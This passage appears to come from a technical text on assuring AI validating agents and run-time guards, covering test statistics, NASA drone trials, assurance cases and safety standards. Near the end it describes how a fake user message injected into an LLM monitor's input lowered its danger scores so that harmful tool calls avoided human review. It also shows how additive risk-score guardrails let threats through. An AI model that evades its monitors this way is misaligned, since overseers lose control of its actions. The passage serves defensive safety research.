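The trials also have to be independent. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) at first reported 280 cases in its test of rules for checking a coding agent, but a review found that most were copies, made by repeating one template for each kind of fault twenty times. If 3,000 trials are rewordings of 30 attacks, they may reveal little more than 30 trials would, and 30 trials without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 10 percent.

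Bloomfield and Rushby add that testers must draw the cases at random from the conditions the system will meet in use, and need a reliable way to tell whether each verdict was right. In the company above, 3,000 unsafe actions would take 300 days to occur naturally, and somebody would have to find the ones the agent missed. Testers therefore usually stage unsafe actions, but the resulting miss rate applies to real use only as far as the staged cases resemble real ones.

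Generated tests can miss many of the requirements an agent must meet. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, had language models write 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, then measured how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios covered. Scenarios based on a structured description of each industry's rules covered 48.3 percent, compared with 33.1 percent for scenarios built around imagined users. An agent could pass all of the better tests and still break more than half of the requirements. The paper also describes a Vietnamese bank's screening agent that missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Tests that used only unaccented names would not have found that fault.

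Testing alone cannot practically show that failures are very rare. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of airliners, whose critical systems must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours. A system that has run for *n* hours without failure has only about an even chance of running for another *n*, so a test would have to last about a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

Engineers get around this problem by starting with good reasons to believe the system has no faults, usually from proofs and close examination of the design. If they are 95 percent confident of that, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. If a new fleet will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, the engineers need about 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies can complete in six weeks. Experience from the first year then supports the claim for the second. But nobody yet knows how to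 establish that initial confidence for a language model.

### Errors that both components share

A test can also overstate detection by giving the validating agent better information than it will have in use. Suppose the proposer and the validating agent both misperceive the situation in 10 percent of unsafe cases, for instance because they use the same camera. The validating agent can't detect the danger in those cases, so its detection rate can't exceed 90 percent, however good its rules are. If it catches 96 percent of the remaining cases, the overall rate is

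0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4 percent.

With ten unsafe actions a day, that means about 1.4 misses instead of 0.4. Testers who type in a correct description of each scene will still measure 96 percent. To find the shared errors, they have to introduce faults before the information reaches either component, for example by covering the camera or delaying its images.

Shared errors matter most when a designer claims a very low failure rate. Two components that each fail once in 10,000 cases would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent. If one case in 100,000 makes both fail, they fail together at least a thousand times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that there is no feasible way to confirm independence at such low rates, and little reason to expect it, since some situations are hard to interpret. But they think tests can support modest confidence in independence and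 detect signs that it is missing.

### NASA's flight tests

Laboratory tests miss much of what happens to a machine in use. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes 115 flights of an eight-rotor drone at NASA's Langley Research Center. An ordinary commercial autopilot flew the drone, while separate software monitored for hazards and could command the autopilot to change flight modes.

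| Danger | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | An obstacle within 50 feet | Hover |
| Empty battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Loss of the pilot's radio link | Signal below a minimum | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Poor satellite navigation | Too few satellites or too uncertain a position | Land immediately |
| Falling on people | The likelihood of losing control combined with the likely casualties | Continue, fly to an assigned landing point, or land immediately |

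When several dangers arose at once, landing immediately took priority over flying to an assigned point, and both took priority over hovering.

In the first 61 flights, the software only logged the actions it would have taken. Engineers compared the logs with the responses they expected, and in the next 54 flights they let the software control the drone. This is a sensible order for any validating agent. Logging shows, without disrupting anything, how often the agent would intervene, although it can't show whether the fallback works.

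On one test flight, the drone was in a narrow gap between two simulated buildings, above a dense simulated crowd. One monitor recommended hovering and another landing immediately. The software selected landing, as its priorities required, and the drone began to descend before the pilot took over. The test confirmed that the software followed its priorities, but it did not show that they were right, since descending onto a real crowd might have injured someone.

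Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that virtual hazards gave them good evidence that the software did what its designers specified, but not full evidence that the specification would keep real people safe. They also didn't set out to test how well the autopilot flew after changing mode. The component that checks whether a flight mode is available never had to refuse a command in flight, so only laboratory tests covered refusals.

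Some of the most useful events were real rather than simulated. On another flight, a weak radio signal triggered the autopilot's own emergency response just as the drone approached a virtual building, before the research software had reacted to it. Two protective systems can easily give conflicting commands, and NASA went on to study how to coordinate them. Later in that flight, the battery monitor correctly detected a low charge, and the team ended the flight.

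The software produced results at least once a second, and the autopilot responded as expected in almost all cases. Ancel and colleagues don't report a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. Even if all 54 flights with active control had been free of failures, they would only support the claim that the failure rate is below about 5 percent per flight. The flights show that the design can work on a real aircraft, but there were too few to show that it rarely fails.

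### Writing an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each of those with evidence such as tests, proofs or inspections. It also explains why the smaller claims together establish the main one. Its assumptions are conditions that the argument depends on but the evidence doesn't establish.

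Here is a short case for a delivery robot's validating agent.

**Claim.** In this warehouse, at speeds up to 1 m/s, when the planner proposes a move that would hit a stationary obstacle, the robot hits it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases.

The robot avoids the obstacle if the command reaches the validating agent, the sensors report the obstacle, the agent refuses the move in time, and the brakes then stop the robot.

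| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Every motion command passes through the agent | Inspection of wiring and code; attempts to move the robot by other routes | Nobody adds a new route |
| The sensors report every obstacle early enough (**weakest step**) | 3,000 trials without a miss, using obstacles drawn at random from site records | Future obstacles resemble past ones |
| Given correct readings, the agent refuses every move that leaves too little room to stop | Proof of the checking code | The proved code is the code on the robot |
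| Each verdict arrives within 0.1 seconds | Analysis of the longest possible checking time | No other program slows the computer |
| The robot stops within the calculated distance | Braking tests with a full load on wet and dry floors | Maintenance keeps the brakes in the tested condition |

The sensor claim is the weakest because its assumption is about objects that nobody has seen yet. If the warehouse installs a glass partition, the 3,000 trials provide very little evidence about whether the robot will detect it. The other assumptions are easier to keep true, for example by inspecting the brakes or controlling changes to the software.

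The team also ran too few trials. The 3,000 trials support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for the sensors alone, which leaves no allowance for any other failure. If the team gives the sensors half of the allowance, it needs about 6,000 trials. Even if the team is 95 percent confident in each of the five smaller claims, its confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75 percent.

A reviewer should also look for functions that are not in the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby include this among the basic tasks of verification, because unrequested software can also do harm. A maintenance command that switches off the validating agent would defeat this case even if every row of the table were correct.

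After deployment, the operator can track signs that the assurance case is failing before anyone gets hurt. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that should stay at least a metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the assurance case is probably wrong.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

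An assurance case that is sound when someone signs it may be out of date a month later. Zabolotnii proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, which makes an agent's permission to act depend on evidence about the present situation. The contract specifies what the agent may do alone, which components it may use, which checks are mandatory, who can approve an exception, and what the system must record.

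Suppose an agent is preparing an order for medication:

1. The contract requires a current list of the patient's medicines. The list is out of date, so the agent has to fetch a new one.
2. The contract also requires approval from a qualified clinician. The system checks that one is available before the deadline. If nobody is, the order waits or stops, and never goes through automatically.
3. The clinician approves the order. The approval covers only this version of the order, the patient's data and the rules.
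4. Just before sending the order, the system repeats the mandatory checks and confirms that the approval still stands, as in the insurance example.

The contract fails closed, and a good result on one check can't make up for a failed or missing result on another.

This last rule distinguishes the contract from a common type of guardrail that adds up risk scores and blocks an action if the total is too high. Zabolotnii found an example in a supplier's documentation with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a blocking threshold of 0.6. If a message is 85 percent likely to be an attempt to steal a password but nothing else about it looks suspicious, it scores 0.45 × 0.85, or about 0.38, and passes.

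Zabolotnii proves that the total gives the same verdicts as separate mandatory checks if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. The proof assumes that each signal is either 0 or 1 and sometimes occurs alone. With these weights, the threshold would have to be 0.25 or less, so any single warning would block the action and the weights would not affect the verdict.

Zabolotnii tested the supplier's settings and the mandatory checks on 87 constructed faults in a coding agent's work and 87 harmless cases. The supplier's settings let through 80 of the faults. The mandatory checks let through 7 at first, and none after Zabolotnii repaired the gaps those 7 had exposed. The checks wrongly refused 2 of the harmless cases.

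The checks did not repeat their perfect score on new cases. Zabolotnii had a model from another company write a fresh set without seeing the checks, and the checks let through 35 of its 79 faults. Some of those lay outside what the checks were meant to detect, and two came from a defect in the test. Allowing for these, the checks missed 16 of 62, or 26 percent. A total score with a suitably low threshold missed the same cases, because both methods used the same detectors and neither can catch a fault that no detector flags.

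No evidence yet shows that the full contract works better than other careful designs. In a further test with 72 simulated attempts to merge code, the contract gave the expected verdict every time, but so did a separately written system that tracked the same approvals and changes. All the cases were synthetic, and Zabolotnii hasn't released the original checks. The contract is most useful as a list of questions for a builder, particularly what happens when a result is missing or no reviewer is free. Blocking an action in such cases can also do harm, for example by making a patient wait too long for medicine.

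### Whether a learned validator can carry a safety claim

Bloomfield and Rushby would base the safety claim on a simple guard that engineers can build and verify by conventional methods. They call a system "assuredly guarded" only if its guard perceives the world and chooses a response without machine learning. A drone that must stay inside a fixed area qualifies, because conventional navigation can detect the boundary and a conventional controller can turn the drone back.

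They advise changing the task if necessary so that a simple guard is enough. An automated shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise cyclists. Restricting a payment agent to a list of approved recipients simplifies its task in the same way.

The proposed learned layer above a car's emergency braking has a precedent in nuclear power stations. A limitation system there acts when conditions drift from normal, which makes expensive shutdowns rarer, but the safety claim rests on a separate shutdown system. A learned validating agent could fill the limitation system's role above a simple guard.

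A simple guard may not cover the hazards that matter. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that emergency braking helps prevent rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions in tests by the American Automobile Association. A US study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. Ancel and colleagues see a similar trade-off for drones, where fixed rules are easier to assure but can limit flexibility and efficiency.

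For many software tasks, such as judging whether an email reveals something confidential, no one can write down the correct rule. A simple guard could block every email that mentions a customer, but staff would soon switch it off. The realistic choice is between a learned check with a measured miss rate and no check on meaning, and the learned check is clearly better.

Whether such a measurement is enough depends on how low the miss rate has to be. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 as weak assurance and 1 in a billion as strong. For a learned validating agent, about 3,000 well-chosen trials can support the weak claim. No feasible number of trials can support the strong claim, and we don't understand how these models work in enough detail to support it that way instead. A learned check can therefore support a claim where an occasional miss is tolerable, but it shouldn't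 be the only protection against a disaster.

Even the modest claim is weaker against attackers, because they don't choose their cases at random. Zabolotnii cites a research deployment in which a language model scored the danger of each tool call from 0 to 10, and calls scoring 3 or more had to wait for a person. When testers inserted a fake message from the user, the average score of one harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score was below 3. If those runs had been among thousands of ordinary ones, the average miss rate would have looked very low.

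Zabolotnii treats a learned judgement only as evidence, so the learned check can stop an action that the fixed rules allow but can't approve one that they forbid. Suppose the fixed rules stop 60 percent of unsafe actions and the learned check stops 80 percent of the rest. Together they stop 92 percent. If an attacker defeats the learned check completely, the rules still stop 60 percent. The builder can report 92 percent as the measured performance and base the safety claim on the rules' 60 percent. This seems the right compromise, although only the learned check can stop hazards that no rule covers.

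### What current guidance requires

For drones, the most detailed guidance is F3269-21, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It sets out how to use a component that nobody has developed to normal aviation standards, such as a neural network, by surrounding it with four parts that somebody has:

- An input manager checks incoming data, for example by comparing independent measurements.
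- A safety monitor decides whether the system is getting too close to a limit.
- A recovery function supplies the fallback.
- A switch selects whose commands reach the aircraft.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit, as with the margin inside a drone's virtual fence. Crossing the limit counts as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system, whatever the neural network did.

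The ASTM standard counts a situation as covered only if both the monitor and the recovery function work in it. If the monitor works at every altitude but the recovery manoeuvre needs 50 feet of height, the system offers no protection below 50 feet. A buyer can ask for a written description of the situations covered. The standard leaves the required level of assurance to a separate safety assessment and doesn't cover the integration of hardware and software. Following it gives a builder a sound structure and a list of requirements to verify, but doesn't guarantee a particular failure rate.

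IEEE 7009-2024, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (IEEE, 2024), addresses the fallback more directly. According to its published scope, it includes procedures to measure, test and certify how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong, and instructions for improving a poor result. A graded scale is useful because "has a fail-safe mode" could describe anything from a tested recovery manoeuvre to a robot that cuts its power.

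Guidance for language-model agents is newer and less exact. Researchers, companies and government bodies who met in Singapore in May 2026 included runtime assurance among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They define it as a requirement that an agent's actions and accumulated memory continue to satisfy the conditions that held when it was approved. Developers should check new information before it enters long-term memory and keep earlier copies of that memory to restore if needed. Those who deploy an agent should keep its sessions separate and decide in advance what will trigger an intervention. Monitoring must run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports.

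The principle addresses a problem that few researchers study. Of the 262 papers on testing agents that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 were mainly about behaviour and only 14 about whether results stay valid over time. The difference is large, although one person selected the papers and the count reflects how much attention each topic gets, not the quality of the work. An agent that passed 3,000 trials in March may have a new language model, new tools and six months of memories by September. Its operator then needs to show that the old trials still apply, or run new ones.
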